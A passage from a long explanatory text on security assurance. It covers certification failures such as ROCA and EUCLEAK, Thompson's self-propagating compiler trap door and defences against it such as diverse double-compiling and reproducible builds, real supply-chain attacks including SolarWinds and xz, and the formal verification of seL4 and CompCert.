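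In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in the software library that the German company Infineon supplied with its chips. The library generated keys for RSA, a common encryption method, with a pattern that let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one.

Janovsky and colleagues describe how hard it was to trace the affected products. In June 2017 an Austrian organisation sent all EU countries a warning that named two products. Estonia's national identity cards were not on the list, because they used a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with the cards. The researchers' software later linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those. In later work, which sec-certs' *Research* summarises,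 the group found that each of a dozen components was relied on by at least 10 percent of all certified products.

In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a flaw in another part of Infineon's library. The time taken by one step in making a digital signature varied slightly with a secret number. Someone who had the device for a few minutes could record its electromagnetic signals with about €11,000 of equipment and work out the private key. Affected products included YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in to accounts. Roche reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through some 80 evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability testing.

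These cases are more damaging to the Common Criteria than the Windows 2000 certificate, whose profile excluded determined attackers. The chip evaluations were supposed to cover this kind of attack. They may have caught many other flaws, but the laboratories do not publish what they find, so outsiders mostly learn about the flaws the evaluators missed.

### The 2014 statement and its replacement

By 2005 some of the national bodies had begun to question whether evaluation worked. According to Lipner, they eventually concluded that examining products in detail with extensive design documents brought no benefit. In March 2014 the US scheme, the successor to the center that had run the Orange Book evaluations, stated that broad evaluation of general-purpose operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

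NIAP moved to narrower tests of particular features and dropped the assurance levels in favour of "exact conformance", under which a product must meet all the requirements of the profile for its category and may not add others. The current rules for operating systems come from NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022). NIAP had thoroughly revised the profile in 2015, and a further revision dates from 2025. sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems Version 4.3* gives the profile's assurance level as EAL1, whereas Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 had received EAL4 certificates in 2009.

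In some ways the new profile is more realistic than the one for Windows 2000. It lists network attacks among its threats, and its tests are more concrete and can be read by anyone in advance. In a typical example from Patel, a company claims that its product supports twelve combinations of encryption methods, but the evaluator tries connecting with each one and finds that only nine work.

The new approach makes products easier to compare, but evaluators now do little to look for unknown flaws. They search public sources for known vulnerabilities and try the ones that might apply, acting as an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment. A February 2025 rule addressed another old complaint, that a company could get a certificate while leaving out the features people bought the product for. According to atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, profiles now have to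 cover the main purpose a product is marketed for.

### Europe's scheme in 2026

The European Union chose to keep graded assurance in its own scheme, EUCC, which began to apply in February 2025. Digital Watch's *European Commission launches EU cybersecurity certification scheme for ICT products* reports an official estimate that Europe issues over 60 percent of the roughly 350 Common Criteria certificates awarded each year, so the choice affects most of the market.

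The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) addresses several of the criticisms. The organisation that tests a product may not also certify it, and manufacturers may not assess their own products. Bodies that issue certificates at the "high" level must undergo peer assessment. A certificate normally lasts no more than five years. Its holder must investigate possible vulnerabilities and report any that attackers could exploit, and the authorities can suspend it. But the manufacturer is still the laboratory's customer, so the conflict of interest remains.

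The Commission amended the rules in December 2025 to cover certifying series of products and keeping certificates valid when products change. Details of the scheme were still unsettled in 2026. That April, European Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, called a workshop to harmonise how its members accredited the laboratories.

### The separation-kernel profile

Among operating systems, the one notable success at the highest levels was INTEGRITY-178B, which is used in military aircraft. Green Hills Software received a certificate for it in 2008 at EAL6 with additions. It was evaluated against a protection profile that the NSA had published in 2007 for separation kernels, a design Rushby proposed in 1981 for keeping programs apart. No other product seems to have completed an evaluation against this profile.

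The evaluation was far more rigorous than any that Windows had undergone. Specialists wrote a mathematical model of the kernel in ACL2, a descendant of Boyer and Moore's theorem prover, and proved that it kept programs apart. They kept the model close to the C code but checked the match by review, not proof. The certificate covered the kernel on one particular circuit board with a PowerPC processor.

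The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011, saying that meeting it did not by itself give enough confidence that a larger system containing the kernel would protect national security information. This objection was reasonable, since Rushby's design still depends on trusted programs such as the censor in the encryption device, but it applies to any certificate for a component. Withdrawing the profile left American manufacturers without a standard way to get recognition for a kernel of this quality.

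Few older high-assurance kernels were still for sale by then. Aesec (2017), the company that Schell helped run, claimed that GEMSOS was the only one still on the market, although BAE Systems was selling STOP three years earlier. Aesec also quoted Schell as saying that at least half a dozen such kernels had been used for years against hostile governments without a single reported security patch. That is a better record than Windows has, but far fewer people used these kernels or tried to break them.

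## The compiler attack and the limits of checking source code

An evaluator who samples a product's code, or a mathematician who proves something about it, usually works on the source code, the text that programmers write. A compiler translates that text into machine code, the instructions that the processor carries out, and stores the result in an executable file. If the compiler adds a trap door during the translation, someone who reads the source will not find it.

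### Why compilers compile themselves

Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need a working compiler before they can build a new one. For example, they compile the C source code of a new C compiler with the previous version. They often compile the same source again with the new compiler, so that it benefits from its own improvements.

As a result, an executable can carry information that no longer appears in the source. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives a harmless example. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab character, whose code number is 11. Suppose the compiler doesn't accept \v yet. Its developers write 11 into its source and compile it. The new executable accepts \v, so they can now replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number is then gone from the source, but each compiler executable passes it on to the next one it compiles.

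### Thompson's attack

Ken Thompson, who created Unix with Dennis Ritchie, showed in this lecture how to pass on a trap door in the same way. The target was the Unix login program, which checks passwords. The attacker first changes the compiler's source so that it treats this one program differently:

```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program:
        output the translation, plus code accepting a secret password
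    else:
        output the translation
```

Anyone with the secret password can now log in as any user, although the login program's source is clean. But the test is easy to spot in the compiler's source, so the attacker adds a second one, aimed at the compiler itself:

```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program:
        output the translation, plus code accepting a secret password
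    else if source is the compiler:
        output the translation, plus both of these tests
    else:
        output the translation
```

For the second test to work, the rigged compiler has to output a copy of its own extra code, including the part that does the copying. This is possible because a program can print its own source, and programmers had long written such programs for fun. Thompson's version stores most of its text as data and prints the data twice, once as a list of numbers and once as ordinary text.

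The attacker compiles the altered source with an honest compiler, installs the result as the official compiler, and puts the original source back:

```
compile(source):
    output the translation
```

Anyone who compiles this clean source with the installed compiler gets another rigged compiler. Recompiling the login program doesn't help either.

Thompson had read of the idea in an Air Force critique of Multics and asked readers for the reference, which was Karger and Schell's 1974 report. Recompiling Multics would have removed the trap doors they planted in it, but they pointed out that a trap door in the PL/I compiler would survive, because the compiler was itself written in PL/I. They thought a compiler trap door would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out, and that even several hundred times as much would be nominal to a foreign agent. The Air Force made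 Honeywell hand over all the Multics source so that the Pentagon could recompile it. Van Vleck notes that this was no guarantee unless the Air Force also wrote its own PL/I compiler from scratch.

Thompson did build the attack. He sent the code to Cox, who published it with notes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). Accounts differ about what happened to the attack at Bell Labs. According to Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson used it against another group there, which never detected it. Thompson had also rigged the disassembler, the tool that displays machine code in readable form. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of programming notes, someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and accidentally removed the attack by rebuilding the compiler from assembly language.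 Both accounts may be roughly right if the victims removed the attack without understanding it.

### What the attack proves

The attack shows that clean source code does not guarantee a clean program, even for users who have read all of the compiler's source and compile everything themselves. Proofs about source code have the same limit. Even if someone proves that the login program's source rejects every wrong password, the executable could still accept one.

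The attack shows that anyone who relies on a program also relies on the tools that produced it, so there is more to check, but not an endless amount. It doesn't establish Thompson's broader moral that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

The attack can still be detected. The trap door is in the machine code, where an expert with a trustworthy disassembler could find it, although reading a whole compiler this way would be an enormous job. The attack is also fragile, because the rigged compiler has to match a pattern in its own source. If the developers rewrite that part, the next compiler won't contain the trap door. Wheeler warns that an attacker can plant several triggers in case one fails, but even then the attack would need some luck to last for decades.

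### Controlled tools and trusted distribution

Karger and Schell say that their compiler trap door was the basis for an A1 rule. They say it required the manufacturer to generate new versions from source with a compiler under strict configuration control, so that nobody could change the compiler without authorisation and a record. The Orange Book's text of the rule, as reproduced in *Requirement Directory*, requires strict control of the tools for comparing one version's code with the next, and safeguards for the master copies of "all material used to generate the TCB". That material presumably includes the compiler, but the rule doesn't name it.

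Comparing versions cannot reveal a trap door that a rigged compiler put into the first one, because both versions will contain it. The Orange Book partly addressed this by requiring evaluators, from B1 up, to analyse a product's machine code as well as its source.

The Orange Book called A1's rule on exact deliveries trusted distribution. A guide from the National Computer Security Center (NCSC) divided the process into post-production, transit and delivery, and covered ways to prevent changes and to detect them before installation. Trusted distribution addressed another of Karger and Schell's predictions, that an attacker might intercept an update in the mail or send a false one on forged stationery. But it protected only the route from the master copy to the customer, so customers would still receive any trap door already in the master copy.

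### Diverse double-compiling

Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) introduced a defence against the compiler attack, despite the common view that "there's no defense". Henry Spencer had posted the idea in a few sentences in 1998. David A. Wheeler of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government, named it diverse double-compiling, proved that it works under stated assumptions, and tried it on real compilers.

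Suppose A is the executable of the compiler to be checked and S is its published source. The compiler's developers say they built A by compiling S with the compiler itself. The tester also needs T, a second compiler for the same language, preferably from unrelated developers.

1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the tester hasn't reproduced the conditions under which the developers built it. (A rigged compiler also passes this step.)
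2. Compile S with T, and call the result B. Its machine code will differ from A's, because T translates differently, but B should behave as S describes.
3. Compile S with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is honest, then A and B are two translations of the same source, so they should behave in the same way. Given S as input, A produces A, and B must therefore produce A as well. If A is rigged and T is not, B has no trap door, so C has none either and differs from A. Writing c(S, X) for the result of compiling S with X, the test is whether

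A = c(S, c(S, T)).

If the developers built A with a different compiler, the tester first compiles that compiler's source with T and then uses the result to compile S.

The test works only if neither T, nor the machine that runs it, nor the program that compares the files contains a trap door that affects the outcome. T can be slow or have unrelated faults, but it must interpret the source as its developers intended. The compiler that S describes must be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. The tester also needs the exact source and build settings.

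Wheeler's trials show how hard these conditions can be to meet. Wheeler and a colleague first tried to recreate the copy of GCC, a widely used compiler, that came with the Linux distribution Fedora, but Fedora had not recorded enough detail. Wheeler then built a copy of GCC 3.0.4 for the test and used Intel's compiler as T. The first result didn't match. After a long search, Wheeler found that GCC's build procedure reused a library from an earlier stage, although its documentation said that it recompiled everything. Once Wheeler corrected this, the files were identical. In a small C compiler called tcc, two bytes that the programmers had never set caused a difference. Wheeler also tested a Lisp compiler that another researcher had rigged. The test detected the rigging, and the code that differed referred to the login program.

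A mismatch therefore means only that some assumption failed, and the cause may be innocent. A match is much stronger evidence, because to fake one an attacker would have to rig both compilers with identical trap doors without knowing which second compiler the tester would choose. The tester can also repeat the test with a third compiler, or with one that no outsider has seen. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, would be a good candidate for T.

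But a match only shows that A corresponds to S, so somebody still has to read S. Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker adds malicious code to the source of one version and removes it from the next. The later source is clean, but its executable may not be, because the bad version compiled it. Testers therefore have to check every release before anyone compiles with it, or at least check often and unpredictably.

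### Reproducible builds

Fedora's missing records were part of a wider problem with reproducing builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Builds often differ because compilers insert the time of day, or because file systems list files in a different order. The Reproducible Builds Project works on removing such differences. Members of the Debian Linux community launched it in 2015, according to *Lila* (2026).

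If a program's build is reproducible, several independent people can rebuild it and compare their results with the official file. An intruder who has tampered with the manufacturer's build machine or download server then has to tamper with their machines too to avoid detection. This does not defeat Thompson's attack, because people who all use the same rigged compiler will get the same rigged program and their results will match. They would need diverse double-compiling as well. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that reproducibility doesn't replace reading the source either, since a reproducible program can still be insecure.

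### Starting from a small seed

A Linux distribution builds its software from a bootstrap seed, a set of ready-made executables that it can't build from source until it has a compiler. For NixOS, the seed is about twenty programs. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed what an attacker could do by replacing one of them, strip, instead of the compiler. Strip removes unneeded information from finished executables.

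NixOS runs strip on nearly every program it builds, including each new copy of strip. The rigged copy added its code to the next one, and so on through the build, while the source and build instructions stayed clean. The final strip then added the code to other programs. Malka and colleagues built a complete graphical installer without failures, and almost every executable in it carried the extra code, which in their demonstration only printed a message. Because strip works on machine code, the attack doesn't have to match a pattern in any source, so it is much less fragile than Thompson's version. Rebuilding NixOS elsewhere would not reveal the attack if everyone started from the same seed.

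One response is to shrink the seed until a person can check it. Guix, another Linux distribution, starts from a program of 357 bytes, partly because of Thompson's lecture, according to a comment in the online discussion *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler*. The seed does little more than turn pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Developers use it to build a slightly more capable tool, then simple assemblers, a basic C compiler, an old version of GCC, and finally a modern one. An expert can check 357 bytes by hand, but the source code for the later steps is far longer, and the process also relies on the machine's kernel and a ready-made interpreter that runs the build.

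| Method | What users no longer have to trust | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted distribution | The route from manufacturer to customer | The master copy and the tools that produced it |
| Diverse double-compiling | The executable of the compiler under test | The second compiler and the machine that runs the test |
| Reproducible builds | The manufacturer's build machine and download server | The tools that everyone uses for rebuilding |
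| A small seed | Large inherited compilers and tools | The seed, the kernel and the interpreter that runs the build |

With any of these methods, users still have to trust the source and the hardware. Thompson warned that a trap door in microcode would be almost impossible to detect. Wheeler answers that microcode is software, so testers could apply the same methods to it if they had its source. Chips are harder to compare because testers would have to examine tiny structures with instruments such as electron microscopes, and ordinary manufacturing defects would look like differences. Manufacturers also keep details of the finished layout secret, sometimes even from the chip's designers.

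### Attacks on real build systems

The nearest real case to Thompson's attack is arguably Induc, a 2009 virus that infected Delphi, a programming tool for Windows. *Ken Thompson* (jpluimers, 2016) cites it as an example. Induc altered a standard library on a developer's machine, so every program the developer then compiled carried the virus and could infect the machines of other Delphi developers. Like Thompson's attack, it spread through compilation, but it was in the library rather than the compiler, so a clean copy of Delphi removed it.

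In 2015, XcodeGhost used the first half of Thompson's method. Someone posted rigged copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps, on Chinese file-sharing sites, which developers used because downloads from Apple were slow. The copies added malicious code to apps built with them but did not plant anything in later versions of Xcode. Some of these apps, including a version of WeChat, got past Apple's review. Developers could have avoided the rigged copies by downloading Xcode from Apple, which is the kind of protection trusted distribution was meant to give.

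The SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, also left the official source clean. Intruders, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, put a program on the company's build server. When the compiler started work on Orion, a network management product, the program swapped one source file for a version with a trap door, then restored the original. The compiler was unmodified, but the effect was the same as in Thompson's attack. SolarWinds signed the update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Trusted distribution would not have helped, because customers received exactly what the company had built. An independent rebuild from the official source would have exposed the change, but outsiders didn't have that source.

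The attack on xz, a compression tool in most Linux systems, came from one of its maintainers. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years, gained the right to publish releases, and hid machine code in files that looked like test data. The release packages of early 2024 contained a build script, absent from the public source repository, that extracted this code and built it into the xz library. On some systems the remote login program loaded that library, which let the attacker run commands on the machine. Like Karger and Schell's trap door, this one worked only for someone with a secret key. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. The source was not clean, and people failed to find the trap door earlier because they had not examined the published files closely enough. Rebuilding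 from the release packages would have reproduced it.

More recent attackers have mostly stolen credentials. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, by stealing developers' credentials and using them to publish infected versions of their other packages. Arghire (2026), in *Rust Supply Chain Attack Linked to North Korean Hackers*, reported that hackers had published a version of the Rust package arrayref that fetched malicious code from a remote server. Rust's memory safety does not prevent this kind of attack. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) described how attackers used a leaked key to publish a malicious release of LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models. The same month, Kovacs (2026), in *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud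 CLI*, reported that a hacker had used a developer's account to replace the executables of a cloud company's command-line tool. Rebuilding from source could have exposed the replaced OVHcloud files, but it would have reproduced the malicious arrayref package.

None of these attackers needed a compiler that inserts a backdoor into later versions of itself, because a stolen password was easier to get and worked well enough. As with Enigma, the absence of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has used one.

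## Verified implementation: seL4 and CompCert

Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling can show that an executable matches its source code, but not that the source is correct. The Orange Book's drafters dropped class A2, "Verified Implementation", because nobody could meet its requirements in 1983. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), the first kernel whose program was verified directly was Kit, a very small experimental system of the 1980s. In July 2009 a group in Sydney finished verifying the C code of seL4, a kernel meant for practical use. Around the same time, Xavier Leroy's group at INRIA, the French national institute for computing research, verified most of the C compiler CompCert.

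### Refinement

Both groups proved a relation called refinement. A program refines a specification if every behaviour of the program is one that the specification allows, where a behaviour is a possible history of what the program's users can see. With Beh(X) for the set of all behaviours of X, this is

Beh(program) ⊆ Beh(specification).

Suppose a kernel hands out four pages of memory, numbered 0 to 3. The specification keeps a set called Free, and the program keeps a list of flags:

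```
specification:
    if Free is empty, return "none"
    otherwise remove any page from Free and return it

program:
    for i = 0, 1, 2, 3:
        if flag[i] == 1:
            flag[i] = 0
            return i
    return "none"
```

If pages 1 and 3 are free, the specification allows either as the answer, so it is fine that the program always returns 1. To prove refinement for every case, one first states that the program and the specification correspond when flag[i] is 1 exactly for the pages i in Free. One then shows that if they correspond before a request, the specification allows the program's answer and they still correspond afterwards. By induction, the program never gives a forbidden answer, however many requests it handles.

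Suppose the programmer lets the loop run to 4 by mistake. The program works as long as some page is free, so a quick test would probably pass. When no page is free, it reads past the end of the flags and may hand out page 4, which doesn't exist. The specification allows only "none" in this case, so nobody could complete the proof.

Class A1 left this step to an informal comparison of specification and code. A refinement proof shows that the program has only behaviours the specification allows, so any property that holds for every behaviour of the specification also holds for the program. Researchers can then prove such a property of a short specification instead of proving it directly of the code.

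### From specification to machine code

seL4 is a member of the L4 family of microkernels, developed at NICTA, a research institute funded by the Australian government, and the University of New South Wales. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, gave its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. Like PSOS, it controls access with capabilities.

The researchers described the kernel at four levels of detail:

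1. The abstract specification gives the effect of each system call and the form in which programs pass their requests, but leaves out how the kernel does the work.
2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into the language of the theorem prover.
3. The C code is a fast version that programmers wrote by hand from the prototype.
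4. The binary is the machine code that runs on the processor.

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) explain how they joined these levels using Isabelle/HOL, which checks every step of a proof that people write with its help. They proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. Their model lets a user's program change anything in its own memory at any time and make any request of the kernel. The proof therefore covers malicious programs, including attacks that nobody has thought of, which no tiger team could test for. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, send it into an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

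The 2009 proof stopped at the C code and relied on the compiler to translate it correctly. To check the binary, the team used a formal model of the ARM processor that other researchers had tested against real chips. A tool used this model to translate each function in the binary into logic, and automatic solvers then tried to show that it refined the matching C function. If a rigged compiler had added a trap door to one of these functions, the check would have failed. The check succeeded for all the C functions in the original proof at a low level of compiler optimisation, which made system calls 15 to 38 percent slower. At the usual level, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. Users still have to trust the translation tools and solvers, but these are a much smaller risk than a whole compiler and linker.

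### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel can follow its specification exactly and still leak secrets if the specification allows the leak. Klein and colleagues therefore proved separate security theorems about the abstract specification and used refinement to extend them to the code.

The builder of a system on seL4 writes a policy that groups programs and memory under labels and lists what each group may do to the others. The integrity theorem guarantees that a program can change only what the policy lets it change. A companion theorem guarantees that programs can't acquire more rights than the policy gives them, provided the policy doesn't let separate groups pass capabilities to one another. The two proofs took 7.4 person-months, and the team estimated that working directly on the C code would have taken at least ten times as long. A builder can exempt trusted programs from the conditions,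 but must then show by other means that they don't abuse their rights, as with Rushby's print spooler.

For confidentiality, the team used a version of noninterference that allows permitted flows, such as those through a declassifying program. If two machine states differ only in parts from which information may not flow to a given program, that program must not be able to distinguish the states that result when the kernel takes a step from each.

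Researchers already knew that refinement alone does not preserve noninterference. In the memory example, a program that returned page 1 when a secret bit was 0 and page 3 when it was 1 would still refine the specification. The team had to remove from the abstract specification every such choice that users could see and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months spent on confidentiality. They also changed the scheduler to switch between groups of programs in a fixed order, so that one group could not signal to another by affecting when the other ran.

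The proof exposed several channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The team closed most of them by restricting how builders can configure the system. For example, all interrupts except the timer's must be disabled, so drivers have to poll their devices.

### What it cost

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing, writing and testing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General tools and libraries for the proof | 9 |
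| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proving that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Verifying a faster route for common messages | 0.4 |
| Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Checking the binary | 2 |
| Specifying and proving how to set up a system's capabilities | 2 |

The total is about 31 person-years. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) puts the original refinement proofs at around 165,000 lines, or 19 per line of C. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

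Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its correctness proof at $362 per line of code, and estimated that a team could repeat the work with the existing tools for $127 per line. They compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a Common Criteria evaluation at EAL6, which requires no code proof. The comparison is rough. Slides from NICTA (2009) put the project's cost at $6 million, or about $690 per line, so the $362 figure depends on a lower price for a person-year. The slides also put the cost of an EAL6 evaluation at $87 million, ten times what the rule of thumb implies. Klein and colleagues made the same error in their 2009 paper and later corrected it.

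The seL4 team verified code at about the same rate as the project that verified the Encrypted Packet Interface in Gypsy. The 11 person-years of proof specific to seL4 come to between three and four lines of C per person per day, assuming 220 working days a year, and the Gypsy project managed two to six lines. But seL4 is about twice as long, and its parts depend on each other so much that the team had to prove more than 150 properties of its data structures and algorithms, most of them interrelated. Proving these properties took about 80 percent of the effort in the first refinement proof.

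### The flaws the seL4 team found

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Testing and student projects, before the proof about the C code | 16 in the C code |
| Relating the two specifications | About 250 in the specifications |
| Relating the C code to the executable specification | 144 in the C code |
| Integrity and confidentiality | None in the code, but several unexpected channels |
| Checking the binary | No compiler flaws, a few harmless mismatches |

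The 144 flaws in the C code were mostly typing errors, misreadings of the specification, and places that programmers had forgotten to update. Many could still crash the kernel or open a security hole. On ARM, for instance, the interrupt controller returns 255 to signal that no interrupt is waiting, but one line of the kernel compared that value with 0. The team had already found the serious design errors, such as missing checks on user input, while relating the two specifications.

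Proof found 90 percent of the recorded flaws in the C code, but ordinary testing might have found more with more time. The NICTA slides list only two months of debugging and testing. As with LOCK, no second team built the same kernel by conventional methods for comparison.

### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems hold.

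| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and controlling hardware, are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a proper starting state |
| Hardware | The processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly, and this has no other effect on its behaviour |
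| Direct memory access | Devices that read and write memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly |
| The prover | Isabelle checked this proof correctly, and its logic is consistent |

SCOMP's designers solved the problem of direct memory access with special hardware. On seL4, the builder has to verify the driver of any device that uses it, even though the driver runs outside the kernel.

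The confidentiality theorem doesn't cover timing channels, because none of the models of seL4 include time. A program can sometimes time its own memory accesses to learn which parts of the processor's cache another program has used. The proof that seL4 prevents this was still unfinished in June 2026, when Sison (2026) described the obstacles in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*. The 2014 proofs also covered only machines with a single processor.

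Each processor family needs its own proofs, and not every property holds on every platform. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM, the kind of processor in current phones, was not completed until 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

The list is more complete than anything an A1 evaluation provided. According to *Which code is verified?*, an explanation on the project's forum, every piece of C code in the kernel has a proof, has an explicit assumption about it, or never runs; otherwise the proof fails. The LOCK team had matched only part of its code to the specification.

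### CompCert's theorem

Checking the output of an ordinary compiler is one way to extend a proof to machine code. Leroy's group instead verified the compiler. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, the idea goes back to a 1967 proof for a compiler that translated only arithmetic expressions. A computer checked that proof in 1972. CompCert covers a large subset of C. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a version that produced PowerPC code. The group wrote and verified it in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle.

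In words, the theorem is that if compilation succeeds, the compiled code behaves as the source program prescribes. In symbols, for every source program S and compiled program C,

if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S is safe, then Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(S).

Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler accepted S and produced C. S is safe if it never does anything that the C language leaves undefined, such as dividing an integer by zero. The conclusion is again refinement, with the source program as the specification.

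Both conditions limit the guarantee. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so users still have to find out whether CompCert accepts theirs. The theorem also doesn't cover unsafe programs, and seL4 is unsafe by a strict reading of the C standard because it treats some ordinary numbers as memory addresses. When Klein and colleagues first compiled seL4 with CompCert, the verified kernel crashed. Their instructions to the linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one file, had relied on conventions specific to the GCC compiler. That was easy to fix, but CompCert's theorem still didn't strictly apply to seL4, so they checked GCC's output directly.

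In the versions of CompCert that researchers tested around 2010, the proof did not cover the code that read and simplified the C text before the verified stages began. Users also had to trust the assembler and linker, the formal descriptions of C and of the processor, Coq itself, and the compiler that built CompCert.

### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that have only one correct result, because they avoid the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined and don't depend on the 52 choices it leaves to the compiler. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers printed. If the numbers differed,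 at least one compiler was wrong, usually the one that disagreed with the majority.

In three years, researchers at the University of Utah reported more than 325 new flaws in compilers, including GCC and LLVM, the two most widely used open-source ones. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. For example, the version of GCC in one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a five-line function that compared 1 with 255, so that the result was that 1 was greater. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reports their highest priority, which blocks a release.

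CompCert produced wrong code too, but the errors came from its unproved parts. Another problem came from the description of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. CompCert could therefore generate an invalid instruction, which the assembler rejected. After fixes by Leroy's group, the development version of early 2011 was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong code, even after about six years of processor time. The researchers were struck to find no errors in CompCert's optimisation stages, where they had found errors in all the other compilers.

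This is unusually good evidence for code proof, since the same test found errors in every unverified compiler. But Csmith didn't generate programs with strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, and CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than GCC, which gives it fewer chances to go wrong. Developers can also patch an unverified compiler until it passes a particular test. By 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, could run a million of its programs through LLVM overnight without a failure. This showed that LLVM's developers had fixed the flaws Csmith could find, but CompCert's theorem also covers programs that Csmith would never generate.

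### Bugs in verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree with each other even when some fail or messages get lost. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results.

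The study found the bugs in the specifications, the verification tools, and the shim layer, which is the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system (quoted in Faria 2017, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*). The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, and found none.

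Both results matter to anyone who runs such a system. The proofs worked as intended, in a kind of program where ordinary developers often make subtle mistakes. But a crash in the shim layer makes a server just as unavailable as a crash in the protocol, and a flaw in a specification is worse because the proof then guarantees the wrong thing.

The 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar result for a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that was verified with Lean, a proof assistant and programming language. Testing the library with malformed input exposed two bugs. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs to run. The other made the library fail when given a particular kind of file. The proofs did not cover the runtime or the property that would have ruled out the second bug.

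### Flaws in seL4 since 2014

The seL4 developers publish the security flaws they fix, so readers can check whether any were in proved code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) lists fixes only for configurations and areas without proofs. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (November 2025) describes a critical flaw that let a program with certain rights crash an unverified version for Intel-type processors.

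In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reported some flaws that also affected verified versions. On some 32-bit ARM systems, a program with enough rights could crash the kernel by asking it to clean the cache for a page that was no longer in use. The kernel also failed to save and restore one processor register when it switched between virtual machines, so one machine could overwrite a value that another was about to read. These errors were in cache management and the assembly code for switching, both of which the foundation lists as assumptions. The same release fixed a flaw in an unverified version for Intel-type processors that let a virtual machine, working with the program that managed it, run its own instructions in the kernel.

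Later in 2026 the developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover, and Anthropic reported several of the flaws they fixed as a result. The developers had also found several of the July flaws while extending the proofs to a version of the kernel for systems that mix critical and less critical programs.

In these four releases, no security flaw occurred in verified code under a verified configuration. This is better evidence than a lack of reports alone, because people and AI models had searched the kernel and found flaws only outside that coverage. A user whose machine crashed in July would still have had reason to be disappointed, since the theorems rule out such crashes when their assumptions hold.

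### Errors in the proof checker

A machine-checked proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. To reduce the risk of error, proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean leave the final check to a small program, also called a kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that an error in this program is a soundness bug if it lets someone prove a false statement. Proving one false statement makes it possible to prove any statement, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction.

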